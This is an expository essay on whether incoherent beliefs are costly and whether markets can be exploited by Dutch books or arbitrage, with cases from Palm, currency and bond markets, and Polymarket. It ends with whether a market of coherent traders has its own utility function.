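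In *Does consistency predict accuracy of beliefs?*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2010) asked people at an economics conference about the test for prostate cancer. Those whose probabilities contradicted one another tended to be more accurate than average, and the consistent ones were substantially less accurate. This striking result comes from only one questionnaire about one medical test, given to a very unusual group.

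Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs doesn't show that there are none. Most researchers assumed that incoherence was costly and never checked, and those who checked and found nothing may have struggled to publish. So their review can't refute the claim that incoherent people lose money, but it does show that the usual confidence in that claim came from theory rather than data.

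Choi and colleagues' result is compatible with the review, because people can lose money without anyone using a money pump on them. To run a pump, a trader has to know the victim's preferences, own the right goods and offer them in the right order, and the victim's preferences must stay the same throughout. Few shops or banks do anything like this. But a saver who keeps $10,000 in an account paying 1 per cent, when the same bank offers 3 per cent on the same terms, gives up a sure $200 a year. Mistakes like this could make a large difference to wealth over a lifetime, and a researcher looking only for money pumps would miss them.

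Competition also makes money pumps less profitable. The dean in the earlier example charged a job candidate with circular preferences $20 for each change of contract. If many universities could offer the same changes, they would undercut one another until the fee covered only the paperwork. Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a general result of this kind in *Safety in Markets*. A monopolist could exploit people whose tastes change over time, but competition among sellers protects them from many forms of exploitation.

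If so, competition can have the opposite effect to the one Nau and McCardle expect, because people it protects from loss have no reason to become coherent. But in a 2004 version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson add that when trading is costly, Dutch books become plausible if people misjudge their own future behaviour. For example, someone might repeatedly pay to join a gym and then pay again to cancel because she never goes.

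### Do markets weed out bad traders?

Markets could still become more coherent without anyone learning, if incoherent traders ran out of money. In the 1950s, Milton Friedman and Armen Alchian similarly argued that even if managers don't calculate how to maximise profit, the firms that survive will be those that happen to act as if they did.

Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) worked out when this happens in financial markets. Suppose Ann and Ben bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin. Ann thinks the chance of heads is 50 per cent, and Ben thinks it is 70 per cent. Both value every doubling of wealth equally. The best plan for each is then to divide their wealth between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs, whatever the market odds.

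Each head multiplies Ben's wealth relative to Ann's by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each tail multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. One head and one tail together multiply it by 0.84. If they start equally rich, then after 100 tosses with 50 heads Ben has about one six-thousandth as much as Ann.

The general result also takes account of patience. Write β for the weight a trader gives to the next period compared with this one, pₛ for the true probability of outcome s, and qₛ for the trader's own probability. In the simplest case, where the same risks recur independently each period, the trader's survival index is

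ln β − Σ pₛ ln(pₛ/qₛ).

The sum is zero for someone with correct beliefs and grows as beliefs get further from the truth. If markets are complete, meaning people can trade every risk in advance, and the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds, only traders with the highest index survive in the long run, whatever their attitudes to risk. If all traders are equally patient and at least one has correct beliefs, everyone with persistently wrong beliefs eventually loses almost everything.

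Extra patience can make up for wrong beliefs. Ben's mistake about the coin lowers his index by about 0.087. If Ann's β is 0.9, Ben will outlast her if his β is above about 0.98, because he saves much more.

This theorem assumes that every trader already maximises expected utility. It therefore explains why markets might favour accurate beliefs among coherent traders, but doesn't show that they favour coherent traders over incoherent ones. Ben is as coherent as Ann, and he loses because he is wrong about the coin. Coherent beliefs can be disastrously wrong outside markets too. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that the South African government's belief that HIV did not cause AIDS led to some 330,000 deaths.

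*Market Selection with Differential Financial Constraints* (Guerdjikova and Quiggin, 2019) reviews results showing that correct beliefs are neither necessary nor sufficient for a trader to survive when markets are incomplete. For example, a trader who is too optimistic about an investment may save more than one who judges it correctly, and end up richer.

In Guerdjikova and Quiggin's model, some people can trade fewer assets than others. Suppose Ben receives a salary in certain circumstances and can't sell the right to it in advance. Because he can't bet that salary, he always has something left. If he later gains access to markets that let him bet it, he will eventually lose almost everything unless his beliefs are at least as accurate as those of the people already trading there. Guerdjikova and Quiggin compare this change to replacing a guaranteed pension with one whose members choose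 their own investments.

This version fits the facts better. If real markets were complete and worked as the theorem describes, poorly informed traders should have nearly vanished by now, and they haven't. Guerdjikova and Quiggin cite an estimate that only about half of American households take part in the stock market, so the assumption that everyone trades every risk is far from true.

### Noise traders

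In two papers from 1990 and 1991, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed how people with false beliefs could do better than rational investors. They called these people noise traders because the signals they trade on carry no real information.

Overconfident investors can earn more than cautious ones. Suppose shares return 6 per cent a year on average with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and a safe bond returns 2 per cent. A cautious investor who understands the risk puts half her money in shares and half in the bond, and earns 4 per cent on average. A noise trader who underestimates the risk puts everything in shares and earns 6 per cent on average. Large ups and downs reduce long-run growth, but his wealth still grows faster, at about 4 per cent a year compared with about 3.5 per cent for hers.

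The cautious investor hasn't made a mistake, since she prefers steadier returns. The noise trader is taking more risk than he would want if he understood it, and he grows richer as a result. Too much overconfidence would still hurt him. If he borrowed at 2 per cent to hold shares worth twice his wealth, the long-run growth of his wealth would fall to about 2 per cent.

This example treats the return on shares as fixed, as the 1991 paper does. In a complete market, prices would adjust to what people bought, and Blume and Easley's result would apply. In the 1990 paper, noise traders affect prices. Their unpredictable moods make shares riskier, which discourages rational investors from betting against the noise traders, particularly investors who may need to sell soon. The noise traders can then earn an extra return for bearing a risk they created.

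### Order without coherent traders

Markets can also look orderly when nobody in them is coherent. Gary Becker made this point with his random shoppers, now a benchmark for GARP tests. Suppose thousands of shoppers have $10 each, and each spends a random amount between nothing and $10 on apples. They spend $5 on average, which buys five apples at $1 each or two and a half at $2. Some shoppers will happen to buy more apples after the price rises, but the group's demand still falls, as textbooks predict. This result comes from the shoppers' limited budgets rather than their preferences.

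Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder went further in 1993 by having computer programs trade with one another in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers call out prices and anyone can accept the best offer so far. The programs, which they called zero-intelligence traders, named prices at random and neither remembered nor learned anything. In one version, a budget rule also prevented buyers from bidding more than an item was worth to them and sellers from asking less than it cost them.

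A small example shows why a budget rule helps. Two buyers value an item at $10 and $6, and two sellers can each supply one, at costs of $2 and $8. The best outcome is a single trade between the $10 buyer and the $2 seller, for a gain of $8. Without the rule, random traders who keep going will eventually all trade, even if the last two left are the $6 buyer and the $8 seller. The total gain is then $16 − $10 = $6 however they pair up, or 75 per cent of the maximum.

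Now suppose the rule applies and buyers and sellers meet in random pairs. The buyer names a random price between zero and her value, the seller names a random price between his cost and $10, and they trade if her price is at least as high as his. The best pair is the most likely to agree and trades first 60 per cent of the time. The $6 buyer and the $8 seller then cannot trade, so the gain is the full $8. In the other 40 per cent of cases, two less valuable trades take place and the gain is $6. On average, these traders achieve 90 per cent of the possible gain even though they choose their prices at random.

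In Gode and Sunder's markets, the random programs with the budget rule achieved nearly 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade on average, about as much as human traders in the same markets. Without the rule, they did much worse. The rule gives them a small part of what we normally mean by rationality, since it stops them from trading at a loss. But they still had no stable preferences over prices, and a program might turn down a good offer one moment and accept a worse one the next.

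The random programs did less well on prices than on efficiency. Their prices varied more than the human traders' did, and Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten later showed that with some patterns of supply and demand, the programs' prices don't settle near the level that economic theory predicts. So we can sometimes tell from prices that traders are choosing at random, even when we can't tell from efficiency.

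Real traders are more capable than these programs, and List and Millimet found that outcomes in their field markets quickly converged to the standard economic predictions. Coherent traders would produce those outcomes, but so might people who reverse their preferences, if the trading rules stopped most of them from making bad deals.

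## Can sure profits be extracted from financial markets?

Financial markets are the usual example of a system that nobody can exploit. If two brokers quoted different prices for the same share, a trader could buy from one, sell to the other and keep the difference. This is arbitrage, a set of trades that yields a profit with no risk and no net outlay. Anyone who finds an arbitrage will repeat it until prices move and the profit disappears, so economists usually assume none are left. For most people this is very nearly true, but some exceptions have lasted for months or years in some of the world's largest markets.

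### Prices without arbitrage

Suppose the economy will either boom or slump next year. A share costs $100 today and will be worth $120 in a boom and $90 in a slump, and anyone can borrow or lend without interest. These figures imply that the right to receive $1 only in a boom should cost about 33 cents today, and the right to receive $1 only in a slump about 67 cents. Economists call these state prices. At these prices, the two rights together guarantee $1 and cost $1, and the share costs 120 × 1/3 + 90 × 2/3 = $100.

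Now suppose a bank sells an option that pays $20 in a boom and nothing in a slump. It is worth $6.67 at the state prices, but the bank asks only $5. A trader buys three options for $15. She then short sells two shares, which means she borrows them and sells them, for $200. This leaves her with $185. In a boom, her options pay $60 and she spends $240 buying back the shares she owes. In a slump, her options pay nothing and she spends $180 on the shares. She ends up with $5 either way.

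In general, write Pₖ for the price of asset k and Xₖ(s) for what it pays in state s. If people buy and sell at the same prices and there are finitely many states, a market has no arbitrage if and only if there are positive numbers q(s), the state prices, such that for every asset

Pₖ = Σ q(s)·Xₖ(s).

If state prices exist, arbitrage is impossible. The cost of any portfolio is then a weighted sum of its payoffs, with positive weights, so a portfolio whose payoff is never negative and sometimes positive must have a positive cost. Conversely, if arbitrage is impossible, state prices exist, by a standard theorem of linear algebra. Only one set of state prices fits in a complete market, but several may fit in an incomplete one.

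Arbitrage is therefore the market's version of a Dutch book. State prices obey the laws of probability once we divide them by their total, and a trader can take money from a market with no consistent state prices, just as a bookmaker can from a person with incoherent odds. Nau and McCardle derive both results from one theorem. Their version rules out only profits that are certain in every state, so some state prices can be zero. It also covers dealers who buy at one price and sell at a higher one. Some set of state prices must then value every asset between its two prices. This condition does not settle whether a market also has a utility function.

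State prices reflect how much traders value an extra dollar in each state as well as how likely they think that state is, so they are not forecasts. If a dollar in a boom is priced at 33 cents, traders could think a boom has a one in three chance, or they could think a boom is as likely as a slump but value an extra dollar twice as much in a slump. Traders may also be wrong about the chances. If the true chance of a boom were one in twenty, buyers of the $100 share would lose $8.50 on average. But anyone who bet against the share could still lose money in a boom, so there would be no arbitrage.

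Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract*, distinguish the same two claims about markets: that there is no free lunch, and that the price is right. The second claim is very hard to test because nobody can observe what a share is truly worth. But two identical assets should have the same price whatever they are worth, so the best tests compare pairs of nearly identical assets.

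### 3Com and Palm

In March 2000 the computer-networking company 3Com sold about 5 per cent of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have been worth at least as much as 1.525 Palm shares, and should have been worth more, since 3Com also had a profitable business and over $10 a share in cash and securities.

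At the end of the first day, Palm closed at $95.06 and 3Com at $81.81. In theory, a trader could buy one 3Com share for $81.81, sell 1.525 borrowed Palm shares for $144.97, and keep the difference of $63.16. When 3Com distributed its Palm shares to its shareholders, she would give hers to the lender. She would then owe nothing and still own a share in what remained of 3Com.

These prices implied that the rest of 3Com was worth minus $22 billion. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* pointed out the discrepancy the next day, yet it took 47 trading days to disappear. Lamont and Thaler looked at all 18 cases between 1996 and 2000 in which a company sold a small part of a subsidiary and announced that it would give away the rest. They found the same contradiction in six, and in five it lasted about two months or more.

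The trade was difficult because few people could borrow Palm shares. Only a twentieth of the company was on the market, and the brokers and institutions that controlled much of this stock generally agreed not to lend it at first. Those who could borrow it later paid a fee of about 25 per cent a year in April and about 50 per cent after early May, with a peak of 60 per cent, according to a large broker's data in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles* (Cherkes, Jones and Spatt, 2024).

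Such fees could exceed the whole profit. 3Com intended to hand over the shares by 1 December. At 60 per cent a year, borrowing $145 worth of Palm shares until then would cost about $65, more than the $63 gain. At 25 per cent it would cost about $27, so a trader who could borrow shares at that rate had a good chance of making money. But the lender could demand the shares back at any time, and might do so just after their price had risen.

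Lamont and Thaler found further evidence of these costs in the options market, where a trader can create a position with the same payoff as a short sale. On 17 March this position brought in only $39.12 a share, while Palm was trading at $55.25. When they valued Palm at the options price, the contradiction disappeared in all but one week. Lamont made money on the few opportunities that remained, but he and Thaler doubt that anyone could have done so on a large scale. They conclude that Palm's price was badly wrong even though it offered traders no easy profit.

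Cherkes and colleagues think the price was right as well. They argue that the traded Palm shares were worth more than the ones 3Com held, because their owners could lend them out for a fee and 3Com couldn't. If a share costs $100 and its owner can earn $28 by lending it until the handover, a share that nobody can lend is worth only $72. 3Com's board could also cancel the handover. In 2002 Mark Mitchell, Todd Pulvino and Erik Stafford studied 82 situations in which a company looked cheaper than its stake in another firm, and 30 per cent of the gaps never closed, sometimes because of a takeover.

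This explains why traders couldn't count on a profit, but it doesn't fully explain who was buying Palm. However many times a share is lent, someone must end up holding it without earning a fee. Cherkes and colleagues acknowledge this puzzle and suggest that these owners may have doubted the handover would happen, which would have made 3Com a poor substitute for Palm. But in mid-March an investor could have used options to get the same payoff as a Palm share for 23 per cent less, whether or not the handover went ahead. It seems much more likely that some people overpaid, and that nobody could safely exploit this on a large scale.

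### Currencies and government bonds

The Palm episode involved one small block of fashionable shares, but a smaller gap has persisted in the foreign exchange market, where trillions of dollars are traded every day. A bank with dollars can lend them for a week, or it can change them into yen, lend the yen for a week, and agree today on the rate for changing them back. Neither plan carries any currency risk, so both should earn the same return, a condition called covered interest parity.

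Du, Tepper and Verdelhan found in *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity* that covered interest rate parity held almost exactly before 2007. During the financial crisis, some deviations from parity reached 2 percentage points a year. They shrank afterwards but did not disappear. Between 2010 and 2016, the average deviation on three-month loans between banks was 0.24 percentage points across ten major currencies.

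Banks sometimes default on such loans, so Du and colleagues also checked loans secured by very safe bonds. From 2009 to 2016, borrowing dollars for a week and lending yen was profitable 93 per cent of the time after most trading costs. When profitable, it earned an average of 0.17 per cent a year, or about $3,300 on $100 million over a week.

This may not be enough for a bank. After the crisis, regulators required banks to fund more of their business with shareholders' money. Suppose shareholders have to fund 3 per cent of every trade and expect a return of 10 per cent a year on their money. Then even a riskless trade must earn 0.3 per cent a year to be worth making.

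The timing of the gaps supports this explanation, and it is hard to think of another that would fit the dates so well. Banks report their balance sheets at the end of each quarter. The gap on one-week contracts jumps exactly a week before the quarter ends, when these contracts start to appear in the reports, and the gap on one-month contracts jumps exactly a month before. Three-month contracts appear in a report whenever the bank signs them, and their gap shows no such jump.

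According to the economics site VoxEU, the gap may make it more expensive for European and Japanese pension funds and insurers to protect their dollar investments against changes in exchange rates.

A larger price gap has appeared between two types of US government bond. Ordinary Treasury bonds make fixed payments, while the payments on inflation-linked bonds (TIPS) rise with consumer prices. An investor can buy TIPS and sign a contract, called an inflation swap, that exchanges the uncertain payments for fixed ones. She then receives exactly what the owner of an ordinary bond receives. Yet *The TIPS-Treasury Bond Puzzle*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that Matthias Fleckenstein, Francis Longstaff and Hanno Lustig found the ordinary bond was almost always more expensive, sometimes by over $20 for every $100 of face value.

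Kita and Tortorice (2022) found gaps in other countries too, with averages ranging from $1 per $100 in France to $8.71 in Italy. They think the gaps mostly compensate traders for risk, since the trade seems exposed to deflation and turbulent markets. If so, the trade isn't strictly arbitrage. But the payments match if everyone holds the bonds to maturity, so much of the risk must come from what can happen to a trader before then.

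### How a sure profit can turn into a loss

Most traders who look for arbitrage invest other people's money. The main danger, which Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described in 1997, is that those people may take their money back if the trade starts to lose.

Suppose two identical bonds cost $100 and $98 and will certainly have the same price in a year. A fund with $10 million of capital buys a million of the cheaper bonds and short-sells a million of the more expensive ones. If it can hold all million pairs until the prices meet, it will make $2 million. But its lenders allow it to hold only 100,000 pairs for every $1 million of capital. If the gap first widens to $6, the fund has a paper loss of $4 million, which reduces its capital to $6 million. It must then close 400,000 pairs at a loss of $4 each. When the gap disappears, the other 600,000 pairs earn $2 each. The fund has made $1.2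 million and lost $1.6 million, a net loss of $400,000, even though the prices converged as it expected.

The fund's forced trades also push the gap wider, because it has to buy the expensive bond and sell the cheap one. So arbitrage can be weakest when prices are most wrong. *The Dynamics of Financially Constrained Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2017) shows that this should eventually correct itself. After traders lose capital, the gaps are wider, so the remaining traders earn more from them and their capital gradually recovers. In the paper's model, gaps widen most for trades that take a long time to pay off.

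This theory fits bonds with many years to run much better than it fits one-week currency trades, where the gap has little time to widen. Du and colleagues therefore see their results as a puzzle for the theory. The cost of using a bank's balance sheet is a better explanation for the gap in these short trades, because it applies whether or not the gap widens.

*Segmented Arbitrage* (Siriwardane, Sunderam and Wallen, 2025) examined 32 such gaps in the markets for shares, bonds and currencies, and found that the average correlation between two gaps was only 22 per cent. If all the traders who could close the gaps shared the same funds and faced the same limit, the gaps would widen and narrow together.

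One reason is that different trades depend on different sources of money. In a 2022 draft, Siriwardane and colleagues describe how a 2016 reform of American money market funds sharply reduced lending without collateral. Gaps widened for the trades that relied on such loans but not for the others. Traders also specialise. When JP Morgan lost over $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012 and tightened its risk limits, the gap between shares and share futures grew relative to other gaps. Another firm with spare capital could have profited, but it may not have had the staff, contracts or lenders for that trade. So prices in different markets can be inconsistent because different people trade on the gaps in each market.

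### Gaps that last for milliseconds

Price gaps between related investments close extremely quickly in markets where trading is cheap and easy. A 2015 study by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim compared two investments that track the S&P 500 index of American shares: a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. The two prices are almost perfectly correlated over an hour but barely correlated over a few thousandths of a second. When the Chicago price jumps, a fast trader can buy the fund in New York before sellers there raise their prices.

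As competition made traders faster, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the average profit from each one barely changed. Budish, Cramton and Shim attribute this to the rule that the first order to arrive wins. They propose replacing continuous trading with very frequent auctions, so that being a fraction of a second faster would rarely matter.

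In 2022 Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races using messages to the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to trade and so show who lost each race as well as who won. A typical large British share had about one race a minute, most often lasting between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. The races made up about a fifth of all trading, and six firms accounted for over 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

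The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change. But there are so many races that the estimated total is around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, or roughly 50 cents for every $10,000 of trading. This money comes from whoever posted the outdated price. Traders who post prices expect to lose some races and charge everyone a little more to cover the losses, so ordinary investors pay part of the cost.

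### Dutch books in prediction markets

Prediction markets come closest to the textbook Dutch book because their prices can be read as probabilities. On Polymarket, one of the largest, a YES share pays $1 if an event happens and a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't. If exactly one of several candidates will win an election, their YES prices should add up to $1.

If the YES prices for all the candidates add up to less than $1, a trader can make a sure profit by buying one YES share in each. If they add up to more than $1, she can buy one NO share in each instead. Suppose the YES shares for three candidates cost 55, 35 and 15 cents, or $1.05 in total. The NO shares then cost 45, 65 and 85 cents, or $1.95 in total. Two of the candidates will lose, so she collects $2 and makes a profit of 5 cents.

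*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) searched for such trades in questions that Polymarket settled between April 2024 and April 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. It estimates that traders collected $39.6 million. About $10.6 million came from single questions whose YES and NO prices didn't add up to $1, and almost all the rest came from questions with several possible answers. The most successful account made $2 million from 4,049 transactions, which suggests that a computer program made the trades. In one case, someone bought both YES and NO on the same question for less than 2 cents each and made nearly $59,000.

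Traders earned much less from inconsistencies between separate questions, such as who will win a state and by how much. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to look for logical links among more than 46,000 pairs of election questions, then checked the results by hand. Only 13 pairs met their definition, and traders had made about $95,000 from them. The model often labelled loosely related questions as logically linked, and it may also have missed real links.

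The $39.6 million is probably too high an estimate of sure profit, because Saguillo and colleagues treated purchases by the same account within about an hour as a single trade. Someone might buy YES at 40 cents, see the event become more likely, and buy NO at 50 cents half an hour later. She has locked in a profit of 10 cents, but her first purchase was risky. Even a trader who tries to buy both sides at once may get only one of them.

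Their count of missed opportunities is even less reliable. They found gaps in about 40 per cent of the yes-or-no questions, but they worked from past trades and sometimes used prices up to two and a half hours old, so two prices that add up to 60 cents may never have been available at the same time. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026) has since examined which gaps a trader could actually have captured.

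Some apparent price gaps may also be reasonable. A set of shares that will certainly pay $1 in a year is worth about 95 cents today if a safe savings account pays 5 per cent. Jonas Gebele and Florian Matthes addressed this problem of locked-up capital in another paper from 2026. Differing rules for settling bets are a further risk for anyone trading across markets. When two players were declared joint winners of the 2024 world blitz chess championship, Polymarket's rules allowed only one of them to count, and another site could have settled the same bet differently.

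Even with these corrections, traders clearly did make Dutch books against Polymarket. The market's prices were therefore incoherent, but nobody on the losing side needed to have incoherent beliefs. Suppose Ann thinks that an event has a 40 per cent chance and sells YES for 45 cents, while Ben thinks it has a 60 per cent chance and sells NO for 50 cents. Each expects to gain, and either could be right. A trader who buys from both pays 95 cents and collects $1, so Ann and Ben together are certain to lose 5 cents. They could have avoided this by trading with each other. If Ben had bought YES from Ann for 47 cents, she would have been 2 cents better off and he would have been 3 cents better off, whatever happened.

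### Who can profit, and at what cost?

Whether these cases refute the claim that nobody can exploit markets depends on which costs we count. The claim is plainly false if we ignore costs, but almost nothing could refute it if we count every obstacle as a cost. By that broader standard, a market where short selling was impossible would be working perfectly even if a share was massively overpriced, because, as Lamont and Thaler point out, nobody could profit from the overpricing.

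A more useful test is what a particular trader could earn after her own costs. An ordinary investor has almost no chance of a sure profit in the large markets. She can't borrow dollars as cheaply as a bank, she may not be able to borrow a share like Palm at any price, and she is too slow to win races that last millionths of a second. Large banks and funds can earn a fraction of a per cent on some trades, but they need a lot of capital and may have to wait. Only a few specialised firms seem to make near-certain profits all day, and they spend heavily trying to be faster than one another. Newer and smaller markets such as Polymarket are easier to exploit, although the $39.6 million is at most about 1 per cent of what people traded there.

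Markets probably can't do much better than this. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't fully reflect costly information, because if they did, nobody would earn anything by gathering it. Much the same is true of arbitrage, since firms pay for fast computers and set aside capital only because there are price gaps to find. If the gaps disappeared completely, the firms would stop looking and the gaps would come back.

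## Does a market that cannot be exploited have a utility function?

A market that cannot be exploited doesn't necessarily have a utility function, even if every trader in it is a coherent agent. *Why Not Subagents?* recounts John Wentworth's original argument that a market of such traders is unexploitable but has no utility function of its own. Its response to an offer depends on which traders are rich at the time, so knowing the market's total holdings isn't enough to predict what it will accept.

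Suppose Alice and Bob are the only traders in a market that holds 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms. Alice always spends two-thirds of her wealth on peppers and one-third on mushrooms, and Bob does the reverse. Both are coherent. Alice, for example, maximises ⅔ ln(peppers) + ⅓ ln(mushrooms).

If Alice has a share s of the wealth, the fraction of all wealth that goes on peppers is ⅔s + ⅓(1 − s), or (1 + s)/3. The other (2 − s)/3 goes on mushrooms. There are as many peppers as mushrooms, so the price of a pepper, in mushrooms, is

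(1 + s)/(2 − s).

A pepper is therefore worth 1.5 mushrooms if Alice has 80 per cent of the wealth, but only 0.67 if she has 20 per cent. If a stranger offers the market one pepper for one mushroom, the market accepts when Alice is rich, but when Bob is rich it refuses and would make the opposite swap. The market holds 100 of each food in both cases. No fixed utility function for the market's totals can fit both choices, because it would have to rank 101 peppers and 99 mushrooms both above and below 100 of each.

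The difference could come from a bet. If Alice and Bob start equally rich and bet on tomorrow's weather, Alice might end up with 80 per cent of the wealth if it rains and 20 per cent if it doesn't. The bet moves food between them without changing the totals, so the market's apparent preferences depend on its history.

A stranger still can't money-pump this market. Alice and Bob trade with each other until they value a pepper equally, so nobody can profit by buying from one and selling to the other. Neither of them will accept trades that are sure to leave them worse off. A stranger might sell the market a pepper for 1.4 mushrooms while Alice is rich, then buy it back for 0.7 after she has lost a bet, leaving the market with fewer mushrooms and the same number of peppers. But the stranger would have been lucky, because if Alice had grown even richer, buying the pepper back would have taken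 more than 1.4 mushrooms.

In Wentworth's terms, the market has incomplete preferences. Alice would veto a change that made Bob rich at her expense, and Bob would veto the reverse. Adding an extra pepper wouldn't change either veto, so the market has a preferential gap between the two distributions of wealth.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published a dialogue with similar traders, drawing on a public debate between Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky and his own later conversation with Wentworth. In the dialogue, the market gives up 10,000 mushrooms for 25,000 peppers when Alice owns almost everything, but refuses the trade when Bob owns almost everything. However, the market holds about 30,000 peppers in the first case and 120,000 in the second. Alice on her own would also accept with 30,000 peppers and refuse with 120,000, because extra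 peppers are worth less to someone who already has plenty. Those numbers therefore don't rule out a single utility function, while the example with fixed totals does.

### Coherent people, incoherent totals

The combined purchases of two coherent shoppers can also fail GARP. Suppose that in week 1 Alice has $8 and Bob has $2, and that a pepper costs $1.25 and a mushroom costs $1. Together they spend the $10 on 4.8 peppers and 4 mushrooms. In week 2 their incomes are swapped, and so are the two prices, and they buy 4 peppers and 4.8 mushrooms. Each week's basket would have cost $9.80 at the other week's prices, so each week the pair turned down the other basket even though it was cheaper.

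In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how far this can go. They studied a market's excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they own. Write p for the prices and Z(p) for the excess demand. If the traders are coherent in the usual textbook way, Z has three properties:

- it changes continuously with prices;
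- p·Z(p) = 0, because people pay for what they buy by selling something else;
- Z(kp) = Z(p) for any positive number k, because doubling every price changes nothing real.

*Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) gives Debreu's version of the result. For any function with these three properties, some group of coherent consumers has exactly that function as its excess demand at all prices above a minimum, which we can set as low as we like. According to *Monodromy of Walrasian Equilibrium Prices* (Loi and Matta, 2026), the group needs only as many people as there are goods.

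So the coherence of individuals guarantees almost nothing about the market. Its total demand may be inconsistent, as Alice and Bob's was, and the market may have many equilibrium prices. For some markets, no utility function over total goods can explain the demand. But the theorem shows only that such markets are possible, and Debreu designed his consumers to produce them. Each one wants more of one particular good than they own, whatever the prices.

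Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that even if everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income, total demand can still take any form that the three properties allow. Identical tastes don't help much if people spend their money differently as they get richer, because small differences in income then affect total demand.

In Alice and Bob's market, the price at least returns to its old level whenever the distribution of wealth does. Loi and Matta prove that this can fail when there are three or more goods. They construct an economy with several possible equilibrium prices, then follow one of those prices as they gradually move goods among three of the economy's members, keeping the totals fixed. When everyone again owns what they owned at the start, the price can end at a different equilibrium from the one where it began. Loi and Matta don't claim that real markets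 move this way. But if a market has several equilibria, even a full list of everyone's tastes and possessions may not determine what it will accept.

### When distribution doesn't matter

The economist William Gorman asked in 1953 when we can ignore the distribution of income altogether. Write Dᵢ(p, yᵢ) for what person i buys at prices p with income yᵢ. Gorman wanted a single demand function D such that

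D(p, Σyᵢ) = ΣDᵢ(p, yᵢ)

however people divide the total income. Moving a dollar from Bob to Alice must then leave their total purchases unchanged, so everyone has to spend an extra dollar in the same way. Alice and Bob fail this condition, because she would spend 67 cents of it on peppers and he would spend 33.

People can still differ a little. Alice could always buy five peppers first, as long as she and Bob both then spent half of their remaining money on each food. QuantEcon's *Gorman Aggregation* explains that when the condition holds, an economist can work out prices by imagining one household that owns everything, before calculating what each real household gets.

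Gorman's representative consumer has one utility function that works for every distribution of income. In *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024) think it fair to say that such a consumer almost never exists. If so, economists can rarely ignore inequality when they model a market's demand. But a market without a Gorman representative can still have a utility function for its actual distribution of income.

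Decades before Wentworth, Paul Samuelson reached a similar conclusion. An indifference curve joins baskets of goods that a person values equally. *Social Indifference Curves* (Samuelson, 1956) includes a proof that communities have no such curves for their total goods. The economist Pierre Lemieux explains that two totals can be equally good for "society" only if the distribution among individuals stays the same. In Alice and Bob's market, for example, how many mushrooms make up for a lost pepper depends on who is rich.

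### The average person

Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, sound as if they settle the question, but they ask a narrower one. Economists often give everyone in a model the same type of utility function V(x, a), where x is what a person receives and a is a personal characteristic such as aversion to risk. They then let one imaginary person with the same type of function stand for the whole population. Jackson and Yariv require that, for some weights λᵢ that add up to 1 and some value ā,

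ΣλᵢV(xᵢ, aᵢ) = V(Σλᵢxᵢ, ā)

for every possible allocation of goods. In words, the representative's utility from the average allocation must equal the average of everyone's utilities.

They prove that this is possible only if V(x, a) = c·x + h(a), which means that an extra unit of a good is worth the same to everyone, however much they already have. Suppose two people have equal weights and one gives the other a loaf of bread. The average allocation stays the same, so the average utility must too, but it will change if bread is worth more to hungry people.

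The condition is looser when everyone shares the same reward, as members of a household might, but it still excludes most of the functions that economists use. Suppose two people value a shared reward x at

V(x, a) = (x^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a),

where a higher a means more caution. One has a = 0.2 and the other has a = 0.8. Each person's relative risk aversion, a standard measure of caution about gambling a given proportion of the reward, is always equal to their a. But if the pair maximise the plain average of their utilities, their joint risk aversion is

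(0.2x^−0.2 + 0.8x^−0.8)/(x^−0.2 + x^−0.8).

This is 0.5 when x is 1 and about 0.24 when x is 100. The pair becomes bolder as the reward grows, although neither member does, so no single value of a describes the pair.

Yet the average of two utility functions is still a utility function. A pair who maximised it would be a coherent agent, though not of the same type as either member. For private goods, the theorem also requires the formula to fit every allocation, including ones that no market would produce. So Jackson and Yariv give a good reason not to model a varied population as one typical person, but they don't show that a market has no utility function.

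### Kirman's objections

Kirman wrote that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". He gave four reasons. The first is that there is no general justification for treating a group of maximisers as one maximiser. The other three apply even when a representative agent exists.

One problem is that the representative may stop fitting the group when a policy changes. Kirman cites a model by Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe of margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. In the model, a new rule affects only some investors. An economist could construct one representative for the market before the rule and another for the market after it, but the two would differ, so the first would give misleading predictions about the rule's effects.

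Another objection is that the representative consumer may want the opposite of what the people it represents want. In 1984 Michael Jerison found an example with two people who each receive a fixed share of total income. Their combined purchases exactly match those of a single coherent consumer, but that consumer prefers situation A to situation B, while both people prefer B to A.

A direct comparison of the two baskets can't produce this conflict. If the pair could have afforded B's combined basket in situation A, at least one of them could have afforded their own part of it and must have chosen something else. The representative's preference for A must therefore come from how the pair's total demand responds to other prices and incomes. Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, shows that a representative consumer can exist even when the income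 distribution is not optimal under any measure of social welfare.

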